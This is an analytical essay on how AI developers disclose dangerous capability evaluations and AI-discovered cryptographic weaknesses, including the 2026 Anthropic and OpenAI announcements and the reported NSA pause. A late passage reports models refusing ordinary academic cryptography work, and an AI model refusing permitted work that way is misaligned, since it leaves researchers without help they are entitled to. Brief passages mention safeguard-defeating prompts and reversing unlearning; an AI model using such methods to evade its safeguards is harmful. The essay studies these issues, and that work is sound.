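A developer can decide separately whether to publish the fact that it ran an evaluation, the score, the tasks, the elicitation method and any hazardous output.

The fact that a developer ran a test is usually safe to publish. AES is a well-known target for codebreakers, so an attacker learns nothing from hearing that a company tested its model on it, while the public learns that the company checked. But naming an unusual target, such as the control software of one brand of water pump, might draw attention to a weakness that few people had thought about. Omitting a test can also reveal information, because readers may notice if it appeared in every earlier report.

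A score can create an idea hazard by showing that a model can do something dangerous. Attackers may learn which model is worth stealing or trying to jailbreak. But a score doesn't include a method for causing harm, and once a model is on sale, attackers can test it themselves. Officials, hospitals and other developers can't easily run the tests, so they gain more from published results than attackers do. Developers should therefore publish scores by default. The main exception is a success against a named system that people still use, because attackers could learn from it exactly where to look for a weakness.

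The tasks themselves can be a data hazard. A question about how to fix a failed virus experiment, published with its answer, might teach someone a step they were missing. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples: detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, on critical steps in an attack, and on particular pathogens when that information isn't widely known. They show how a developer can still publish a sample question about modifying a virus by leaving out which virus, trait and genes are involved, but keeping enough of the wording to show that the model had to write a detailed protocol. The developer also states that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

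How hazardous an elicitation method is depends on how specific it is. In the AES project, the researcher's main contribution was to stop the model from giving up. Publishing that helps attackers a little, since they could encourage a model too, but it also warns other evaluators that their short tests may be worthless. A prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards of a commercially available model would help thousands of users who couldn't have written it themselves. A developer can usually publish the token budget and general approach while keeping the exact prompt secret until it no longer works.

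The hazardous output, which is the part most useful to an attacker, is often the least useful to ordinary readers. If a model produces a working attack on a bank's encryption, the bank needs to know and a few specialists need to check the attack, but nobody needs the code to understand the AI developer's safety decision. Anthropic could publish its attack code for HAWK because nobody was using HAWK.

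### Why repair times differ

The case for publishing depends heavily on how quickly defenders can act. Software flaws are the easiest to fix because programmers can often write a patch in a few weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw themselves, because software flaws are easier to find than new scientific results. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing a flaw is often good for security, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

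Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key to all of them. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock on every door. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing the flaw, although publishing such flaws was normal in computer security.

A weak cipher, like a software flaw, has a complete remedy, at least for future messages, because people can switch to another cipher. But the weak cipher is built into equipment all over the world, as a master key is, and the owners have to replace it separately.

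Some biological threats have no complete remedy. Researchers have been trying to make a vaccine against HIV for about 40 years without success. Even when a vaccine is possible, people have to develop, test and manufacture it, then give it to millions of patients. Knowing how to make a pathogen may not help much with any of that. Similarly, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better nuclear bunker.

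The next table uses invented figures to show how much time withholding can give defenders. It assumes that defenders know enough to start repairs immediately, and that attackers can use a method as soon as they have it.

| Weakness | Time needed for repairs | Time until attackers rediscover it | Danger period if published now | Danger period if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1 month | 6 months | 1 month | None |
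| Weak cipher | 10 years | 2 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| Weak cipher in equipment designed for quick replacement | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year | None |
| Way to make a virus spread | No complete repair | 5 years | From now on | From year 5 on |

If repairs take R years and rediscovery takes T years, withholding reduces the danger period from R to R − T, or to zero if T is longer than R. Secrecy can therefore eliminate the danger period for a software flaw but only shorten it for an ordinary cipher. To eliminate it for the cipher, defenders would have to replace the cipher in under two years. CIRG recommends designing systems so that people can replace individual schemes quickly, which would protect them more in this example than keeping the secret a little longer.

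Withholding can also slow repairs. People may not pay to replace a cipher without evidence that it is weak, and researchers can't work on a problem they don't know about. If secrecy added three years to the ten-year replacement, the danger period would be 13 − 2, or 11 years, which is worse than publishing everything at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many kinds of AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws, because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one early case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only deliberate misuse, so their conclusion leaves out other effects of publication, such as speeding up useful research and letting outsiders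 see what laboratories are doing.

### Keeping test questions private

Test makers have found several ways to measure hazardous knowledge without spreading it. One is to leave out the most dangerous facts and ask about related knowledge, such as techniques that someone would have to understand first. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, released in 2024, does this with 3,668 public multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that knows the related facts probably knows some of the dangerous ones too, but the test can't show that directly.

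The questions were also intended for research on "unlearning", or training a model to lose particular knowledge. Later experiments showed that further training on a handful of unrelated examples could restore much of the supposedly lost knowledge. After unlearning, a model could therefore score low on the public questions and still be dangerous.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) uses more realistic questions, and the full set is not public. It has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists averaged only 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and SecureBio gave o3 a score of 44 percent on the test. AI developers and other evaluators receive the questions privately. This protects the content and makes it less likely that someone will train a model on it, but most outsiders can't check whether the questions are good or the answers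 are right.

More recent test makers have often withheld less. ABC-Bench, for example, held back only one prompt. Withholding a single item is a better choice when that item is much more dangerous than the rest. When the danger is spread across a test, the makers can publish a random sample and keep everything else private. Suppose they publish 30 questions out of 300, and outside experts find that 6 of the 30 answers are wrong. The experts can then estimate that about a fifth of the whole test is faulty, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 percent. The sample has to be random because otherwise the makers could publish only their best questions.

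Private questions can still reach the company whose model is being tested. Most of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark was private, but in early 2025 its maker, Epoch AI, acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had informally agreed not to train on them. Even without such an arrangement, an evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Readers therefore need to know who could see the questions, as well as whether they were public.

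### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The longest dispute about withholding research concerned cryptography. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency wrote to an engineering society, warning that researchers who presented cryptography papers at an international conference might break the law on arms exports. The NSA said the employee had acted alone. At the conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented papers in place of two students, because the university's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand prosecution. The inventors of RSA also delayed distributing their paper while they took legal advice.

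The following year, the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device. It withdrew the order within months, after public protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued publicly for some limits on publication and agreed to discuss them with universities. In 1981 a committee that included academics and the NSA's lawyer recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication and refuse any changes the agency requested. Davida, who was on the committee, dissented.

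Some researchers took part in the scheme, and public cryptography continued to grow. The scheme avoided a legal fight and let the NSA explain particular concerns, but it couldn't stop researchers who disagreed from publishing, and it had no authority over researchers abroad. Unlike AI companies today, the NSA feared that foreign governments would learn to make better codes, which would make its own work harder. The same codes later protected ordinary people's purchases and messages on the internet, so preventing publication would have done great harm that few people could have foreseen in 1977.

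Withholding had already failed in Britain. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had invented public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, including a version of RSA in 1973. The government kept this secret until 1997, but academics in the United States discovered RSA independently in 1977, so the secrecy protected the method for only four years.

### An attack that stayed secret for 16 years

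Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. It is a way of attacking ciphers that mix the message with a secret key and then scramble the result, over and over again. The attacker chooses two messages, x and x′, and studies the difference between them. Many ciphers mix in the key k with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. After both messages have gone through this step, the difference between them is

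(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference without knowing the key. The scrambling step changes the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. If the attacker can predict the change in one round with probability p, the prediction holds through r rounds with probability roughly p^r, and the attacker needs about 1/p^r pairs of messages to observe it. For a cipher with eight rounds, p = 1/4 gives 2¹⁶ pairs, which is easy to collect. If the designers reduce p to 1/64 by choosing better scrambling tables, the attacker needs 2⁴⁸ pairs.

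IBM's designers knew about this attack by 1974, while working on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES. They chose its tables to resist the attack. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret because explaining them would have revealed a powerful method that worked on many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two researchers in Israel, rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, and their later attack on the full cipher needed 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why DES was so resistant.

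The secrecy worked for the people who kept it. DES was protected, and the NSA presumably kept an advantage over everyone whose ciphers were vulnerable. But other designers couldn't defend against an attack they didn't know about, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it. The unexplained tables in DES also led many academics to suspect for years that the NSA had put a secret weakness into it.

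The main reason the secret lasted so long may be that few people outside governments were looking. Suppose each team of codebreakers has a 2 percent chance of discovering a particular attack in any year. The chance that none of n teams discovers it within t years is

0.98^(n × t).

The secret has an even chance of lasting about 11 years with three teams, but only about eight months with 50. AI models make it much easier to add teams, since anyone with access to a capable model and enough computing power can set one up. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are withholding the methods behind their December 2026 announcement, separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography within a few months. One coincidence can't establish a rate, especially when both companies were likely to test the same famous schemes, but it is a reason to expect much less than 16 years.

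### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. The natural virus rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, this would have reduced the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Newspapers had already reported that the virus could spread between ferrets, and Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September. The board's request drew more attention to the work.

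The plan also needed a way to give the missing details to people with a good reason to have them, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations in Asia. Nobody had set one up, and it wasn't clear who would decide which people qualified. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board considered revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

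No attack using these papers has become public since then. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't prove publication was safe, because very few people have ever had the skill, equipment and motive to make such a virus. A model that can guide someone through laboratory work could make an old paper more useful to an attacker, and nobody can withdraw the paper now. This is the strongest argument for caution with biological details, since a company that withholds too much can still publish later.

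### When OpenAI withheld GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but withheld the largest versions because people might use them to produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages over the following months. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe report that one of them thought the delay was too long compared with the month or so that is common before disclosing software flaws.

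The students showed that people with their level of skill could reproduce GPT-2 themselves. But Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a developer should consider everyone who might misuse a model, not only the most capable. A fraudster who couldn't reproduce GPT-2 still had to wait for somebody to publish it. Once the students published their version, anyone could download it, and OpenAI's delay no longer protected anything. Whether withholding works therefore depends on the least cautious person who can reproduce the result.

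### Proving a discovery without revealing it

A researcher who withholds a discovery may still want to prove later that they had it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they rearrange into a Latin sentence about how springs stretch. Researchers now publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a text of any length. The commonly used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different result. The hash is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable text from it or to find two texts with the same hash.

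In a commitment, a researcher publishes a hash of a text now and the text itself later. Anyone can then hash the text and check that the result matches, which shows that the researcher had written the text before publishing the hash.

In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers briefed on Anthropic's lattice attack, posted a hash of the paper's title. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to recover the title, essentially by guessing every plausible one. He didn't have to break the hash function. A hash hides a text only if the text is hard to guess, because anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches.

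Titles of mathematics papers are fairly predictable, and rumours about the result were already circulating. Suppose a guesser has to make ten choices about the wording, each with eight plausible options. That gives 8¹⁰ titles, or about a billion. A computer that checks a billion hashes a second would need about one second to try them all, regardless of the hash's 256-bit length.

Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string r to the title and publishing

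hash(r, title).

If r has 128 random bits, a guesser has to try 2¹²⁸ strings for each possible title, which is far beyond any computer. The researcher keeps r secret until revealing it with the title. Developers could use the same method in evaluations, for instance to prove they set a threshold before running a test. They would also need a random string, because without one anyone could find a threshold such as "50 percent" by hashing every whole percentage from 0 to 100.

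A commitment proves only that someone had a text, not that the text is true. A dishonest researcher could post hashes of a hundred different predictions and later reveal only the correct one. A researcher with a practical attack on a cipher can offer better proof by decrypting a message that an outsider has encrypted with a new key and published, then replying with the plaintext. This shows that the attack works without showing how, but it also creates an idea hazard, because everyone learns that such an attack is possible. This test wouldn't work for the lattice attack, which nobody can run.

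The guessed title did little damage, because Anthropic published the paper the same day. But it revealed the kind of algorithm and the kind of lattice, which was enough for Aaronson to explain the main consequences to readers before the paper came out. He couldn't see why the company hadn't released the paper once the rumours began, since the attack posed no imminent threat. He had also heard rumours of much worse discoveries, which he could neither confirm nor dismiss. Partial secrecy causes this problem even when nothing dangerous leaks, because people who know that a company is hiding something can't tell how serious it is.

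### Does publishing results speed up AI?

A report that contains nothing useful to an attacker might still do harm by speeding up AI progress. An impressive score can attract investment, and a good test shows researchers what to improve. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who founded the research organisation that ran some of the earliest tests of AI agents, argued for sharing this kind of information anyway. He meant test tasks, results, descriptions of what agents did well and badly, and even some details of how to build the agents.

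The main argument was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company decides how well to protect a model's weights partly by judging what a thief could do with them. Governments are more likely to act when they can see a dangerous skill, and even a careful developer can lose control of a model that is more capable than its tests suggested. Christiano also thought the information would improve safety more than it would speed up AI progress, because people who build AI already have a good sense of what it can do and published results mostly inform everyone else. He roughly guessed that the benefits would be five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

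Part of the case concerned timing. If people make the easy improvements to AI agents now, fewer remain for later, so some of the time lost now comes back. Suppose that publishing a result brings future AI forward by one day, that g days come back later, and that a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, because people will have more capable systems to study and more reason to act. The net effect, measured in present days, is

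g × v − 1.

Christiano's central guess for g was 0.5, though anything from 0 to 0.9 seemed reasonable to him. A later day also seemed worth at least twice as much for technical research. With g = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain and the loss cancel out. Raising v to 4 gives a net gain of one day, but if g is then lowered to 0.1, there is a net loss of 0.6 days. Nobody has measured g or v, so this calculation can't show that faster progress is harmless. The argument about underestimating AI is stronger because it doesn't depend on either number.

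It is also easier to apply now. By late 2026 few governments needed a test to know that AI was powerful in general, but they could still misjudge a particular skill. Codebreaking improved so quickly that anyone relying on year-old results would have had little reason to hurry to replace weak encryption.

Critics worried that developers would compete for the highest score on a published test of dangerous skills, to show customers they had the best model. One suggestion was to publish only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The organisation Christiano founded had done something similar by publishing the number of agents that completed each task. Leaving out model names removes some of the incentive to compete, but readers can't tell which model needs stronger safeguards, so it suits a survey of the field better than a report on a single model.

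Publishing a test of a dangerous skill can do more to speed up the skill's development if the test includes a program that checks the answers. Developers train models by setting them problems and rewarding correct solutions, so they can use a set of ciphers with an automatic checker as training material almost as it is. Test makers who are worried about acceleration should therefore restrict access to the hazardous tasks and the checker, but let developers publish the scores, since rivals can't train a model on a result such as 42 out of 49.

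## Who should be told first, and when?

Someone who finds a weakness should usually first tell the people who can repair it, then independent experts who can check the claim, and then everyone who depends on the system. In software, telling the repairers before the public is an established practice called coordinated disclosure. AI companies tried to apply it to cryptography in the second half of 2026. It worked well for HAWK, because its designers could be warned and nobody was using it. It was much harder to apply to the cryptography behind the internet, because no single organisation can repair it.

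Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a software flaw reports it privately to the program's maker. The two agree on a date when the maker will release a patch and the finder will publish the details. The delay protects users while the maker prepares the patch. The date matters too, because a maker who could postpone publication forever might never write the patch.

A dangerous skill in an AI model doesn't fit this pattern well. If a model can find flaws in thousands of programs, thousands of software makers have to fix their own products, because the model's developer can't do it for them. Someone has to identify those makers and warn them.

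### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

In 2024, O’Brien and colleagues proposed that a body within the US government should do this job. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and divided the work among three groups:

- Finders identify the capability. They can be the model's developer, an evaluator it hires, a government tester or an independent researcher.
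- The coordinator collects the reports, judges how serious they are and passes them to people who can act.
- Defenders reduce the harm. They include government agencies, AI companies, providers of computing power and, for biological threats, companies that make synthetic DNA.

In their worked example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the evaluation for itself and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the same model to find flaws in several industries so that the owners can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally capable model and attacks, but the attack has very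 little effect.

The plan works only if, while defenders make repairs, attackers either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. A leak to a newspaper would reveal the capability, and stolen weights or a rival's progress could give attackers such a model. The example also assumes that defenders can finish most of the repairs in a year. That is plausible for software, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm usually takes much longer, so the hostile state would find most of the old systems still in place.

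O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. They also wanted a lead agency for each kind of threat, because no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by a model. Under the proposal, developers would prepare response plans and set up a way to receive reports from outsiders. They acknowledge that the proposal covers only US companies, law and government. It also built on the reporting duties in the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked seven months after the proposal came out.

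### HAWK and the missing papers

HAWK's designers learned of the attack on their scheme in June 2026, and Anthropic published it in full on 28 July. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process.

The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is turning into a standard, because Falcon depends on a different hard problem. If the attack had worked on Falcon too, publishing would have been a harder decision. Anyone who finds an attack should check whether it works on related schemes before publishing, and a scheme's designers are well placed to help.

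In October, OpenAI released 376 mathematics papers, none about cryptography. Birch found this suspicious and asked why anyone who could break an important code would announce it. In 1917, British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany's foreign secretary offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain wanted the Americans to see it without Germany learning that its code was insecure, so British naval intelligence leaked the text in a way that made the Mexican telegraph company look like the source.

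The missing papers were weak evidence, since OpenAI might have had no cryptographic results worth publishing. But Birch was right to suspect that the companies were discussing more than they published. The frontier developers and the Trump administration had been talking privately about encryption since the summer, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Birch's survey of the published results reasonably concluded that nobody had broken anything in widespread use, but the public record no longer included everything the companies were telling officials.

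### Two weeks with the lattice papers

Anthropic gave its lattice papers to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic also showed the papers to the US government before publication.

By the last weekend of the month, rumours were spreading on social media, including one that AI had found a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers, which could have let attackers recover RSA keys. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase posted that it had seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat. The real result was far less alarming, and the two weeks had at least given experts time to check the papers.

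The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) appeared that weekend. CIRG says it advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and plan for resilience. Its 21 members come from universities, research institutes and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and all serve in a personal capacity. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group and then had to clarify that it was independent of the company. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, pointed out that CIRG's website didn't explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

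The group proved useful the next day, when CIRG published its own assessment alongside Anthropic's papers. CIRG advised people to keep moving to the post-quantum standards and to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also urged NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient, so that people have alternatives if one fails.

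CIRG is right to ask AI companies to share their failed attacks, because attackers would mostly learn where not to waste their time. But the group can assess only what companies choose to show it, and its November statement covers a result that Anthropic was willing to publish.

### The December warnings

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day.

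The NSA told those operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that also secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The instruction didn't reveal which method was weak. Matishak and Martin note that none of the methods had been approved for those networks. The NSA also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a temporary measure for systems that can't yet change. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

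The public therefore learned that it should move to new standards, but not which old algorithm is weak. That is enough for many organisations, because they need to make the same move whichever algorithm it is. But a hospital that can afford to replace only a tenth of its systems this year needs to know which ones to choose. The vague warning also had an immediate financial cost. Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*), although nobody had shown publicly that its signatures were at risk.

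In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Silence at NIST, panic on X*, technologist Christopher Soghoian complained that the experts who could explain the problem were staying quiet. NIST is responsible for civilian cryptography standards but had said very little. That left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful public source of technical information.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government, consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". The New York Times' report about elliptic curves followed two days later, so even the general area of the discoveries stayed secret for only five days after the first warning.

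| Discovery | Who learned of it first | Notice before the public announcement | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | The scheme's designers | At least four weeks | The full attack, with working code |
| Attack on structured lattices | Several cryptographers and the US government | Two weeks for the cryptographers | The papers and proofs |
| Weaknesses in internet cryptography | The US government | Not public | A warning and a remedy, but no method |

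Withholding the dates is harder to justify than withholding the methods. A date might help a rival guess which generation of models made the discovery, but it doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. Without the dates, outsiders can't check whether the companies reported promptly or how long the government waited before warning people. Defenders also can't estimate how much time they have. If the companies made the discovery in June 2026, a rival 12 months behind them might repeat it in June 2027. A discovery in November 2026 would give defenders five more months.

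### What is known about the requested pause

VandeHei reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. They believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three companies had agreed.

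Reuters reported that they had, in an article that appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said the companies had paused at the NSA's request, with Google's research coming to a standstill in November. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The sources also described rules that the NSA was considering:

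- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

The accounts differ on the timing and extent of the pause. Wheatley, summarising the Reuters report, dates the order to the week of the public warning, which doesn't fit with Anthropic pausing in October at the NSA's request. According to Grubbs, the Financial Times described a request to pause and then confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency, which would be closer to a restriction than a complete halt. Anthropic's publication of the lattice papers in late November is compatible with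 a pause if it had finished the research by October.

On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). According to Grubbs, the agency said it was helping the companies protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied trying to slow technological progress. A temporary halt on one sensitive subject could be consistent with that denial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

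Several news organisations reported that the government asked for some kind of pause, so the evidence for the request is fairly strong. Accounts of the dates and of how far the companies complied come from one or two anonymous people, and the exact terms are unknown. If the request was informal, researchers have no published rule to challenge. By contrast, the export-control letter Anthropic received in June was at least specific enough for a customer to contest in court.

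### The rules behind the July and December decisions

The July decision implies that an attack should be published in full if nobody depends on the scheme and its designers know about the attack. The lattice papers extended this to schemes that people do use, as long as nobody can run the attack. In December, people were using the cryptography and the attack might have become practical before they could replace it, so the companies supported a public remedy and kept the method secret. All three decisions are consistent with withholding a method only while publishing it would help attackers more than defenders.

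But these cases also fit a different rule, which is to publish whatever the government accepts. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely in December, and Anthropic showed it the lattice papers in November. We can't tell from these cases which rule the companies followed, because both could have led to the same decisions.

The two rules would conflict if a model broke a cipher that only another country's banks used. Under the first rule, the discoverer would warn the banks immediately, but an intelligence agency that saw the result first might prefer to say nothing and read the banks' messages. The proposed first-look requirement could change disclosure more than a temporary pause would, because it could apply to every significant discovery.

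The December decision also set no date for publishing the methods, and the companies haven't said under what conditions they will publish them. Coordinated disclosure differs from ordinary secrecy because it has a fixed date. The companies could set one now and let independent cryptographers recommend an extension if too many systems were still vulnerable. They could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the methods, so that everyone could later check what they had known in December.

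### Delay, openness and control

The best argument for withholding the methods is that defenders don't need them. A bank can replace elliptic curves with ML-KEM without knowing how anyone would attack the curves, so publishing the attack now would probably help attackers more than it would help the bank. It's an argument for keeping a discovered attack secret, but it doesn't show that companies should stop looking for others.

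Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, supports letting the government decide, and estimates that a pause gains between a few months and a year or two. But a pause also leaves defenders unsure which systems will fail or when, and makes it harder for them to persuade others to act. Meanwhile, general AI progress will continue to make codebreaking easier, so many attacks could arrive at once when the work resumes. A pause makes more sense if theft is the main danger, because an attack can't be stolen before someone has found it, though a thief could still steal the model and use it to find one.

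Supporters of openness point out that outsiders can't check a secret claim. Castro gives two historical reasons to want outside checks. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the government eventually abandoned the project. Later, the NSA secretly influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys. NIST withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

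In both cases, the government wanted people to adopt a flawed system, whereas in December 2026 it was telling them to abandon one. That is easier to accept without proof, because an organisation that follows a mistaken warning wastes money but is no less secure if the replacement is sound. Openness therefore matters most for the replacement, and the public is better informed about that because Anthropic published its lattice results and CIRG assessed them.

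Restrictions on models could also slow the repairs. Grubbs argues that engineers need capable models to identify vulnerable systems, compare alternatives and design secure replacements. Some of his colleagues report that models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers won't get.

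Another worry is that only a few companies and one government have the knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their own systems are most exposed, while their competitors have to guess. On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous capabilities, including codebreaking, for government institutions and national laboratories. That might reduce the number of places a secret could leak from, but fewer people would be able to notice a mistake.

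The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator that both finders and defenders trusted, and their example sent the report to CISA, whose job is defence. The NSA's larger role in 2026 has a practical basis, since VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. A sensible compromise would let the NSA assess an attack but let a civilian agency decide whom to warn.

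Security clearances would also make independent checking harder, because the people best able to catch an error might be unable to read the result. CIRG's members include researchers at institutions in Singapore, Germany, France and Switzerland, many of whom might not qualify for a US clearance. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

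### Can others find the same weaknesses?

The Chinese company MiniMax published its own codebreaking results on 20 November, ten days before Anthropic released the lattice papers. Its researchers gave an unreleased model the harder schemes from CryptanalysisBench. The model produced practical attacks on several designs at full strength:

- Waterfall-256, a hash function: it found two messages with the same hash in 0.045 seconds.
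- Blender-256, another hash function: it did the same in at most 2.3 seconds.
- LOCKER, a post-quantum encryption scheme: it recovered the shared secret in 2 seconds, after reducing a table of numbers from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, or about 700 million times smaller.
- ROLLO-I-128, which reached the second round of NIST's post-quantum competition: it computed a working secret key from the public key in about 6 seconds.

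When Fluri and colleagues tested five models on the same benchmark, only two of the successful attacks at full strength exploited a design flaw. The comparison is rough, because MiniMax chose which results to highlight and used a newer model. But it shows that a company beyond the NSA's reach can do original codebreaking about as well as the best American models could a few months earlier.

It doesn't show that MiniMax can find the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are hiding. The four schemes above were old competition entries that far fewer people had studied than elliptic curves. MiniMax also reported solving dozens of previously unsolved public challenges based on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, but such challenges can be much smaller than the keys people use. In September, for example, AI agents helped set a record by factoring an 896-bit RSA number, which Birch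 notes doesn't endanger 2,048-bit keys.

The warnings make rediscovery more likely, because other teams now know that there is something to find and roughly where to look. Suppose ten teams were already searching, each with a 5 percent chance of success per year. The secret would have had an even chance of lasting about 16 months. If the news tripled the number of teams and doubled each one's chance, that would fall to less than three months. These figures are invented, but any public warning has some effect of this kind, so defenders should assume it will shorten the time the secret lasts.

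Estimates of the American lead vary widely. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects Chinese open-weight models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months. Mowshowitz himself suggests closer to 12 months. All of these are guesses about general ability, and a rival that repeated the discovery might still need years to turn it into a practical attack.

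Replacing the old cryptography will take longer than any of these leads. In March 2026, Google recommended that organisations finish by 2029, though it has since sped up its own plans. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to protect signatures in those systems, and until 2035 for everything else. Even a two-year lead starting in December 2026 would end before any of these dates. Keeping the method secret can therefore protect organisations that move in the next year or two. The rest will have to rely on the attack remaining impractical, and would benefit most from knowing which of their systems to replace first.
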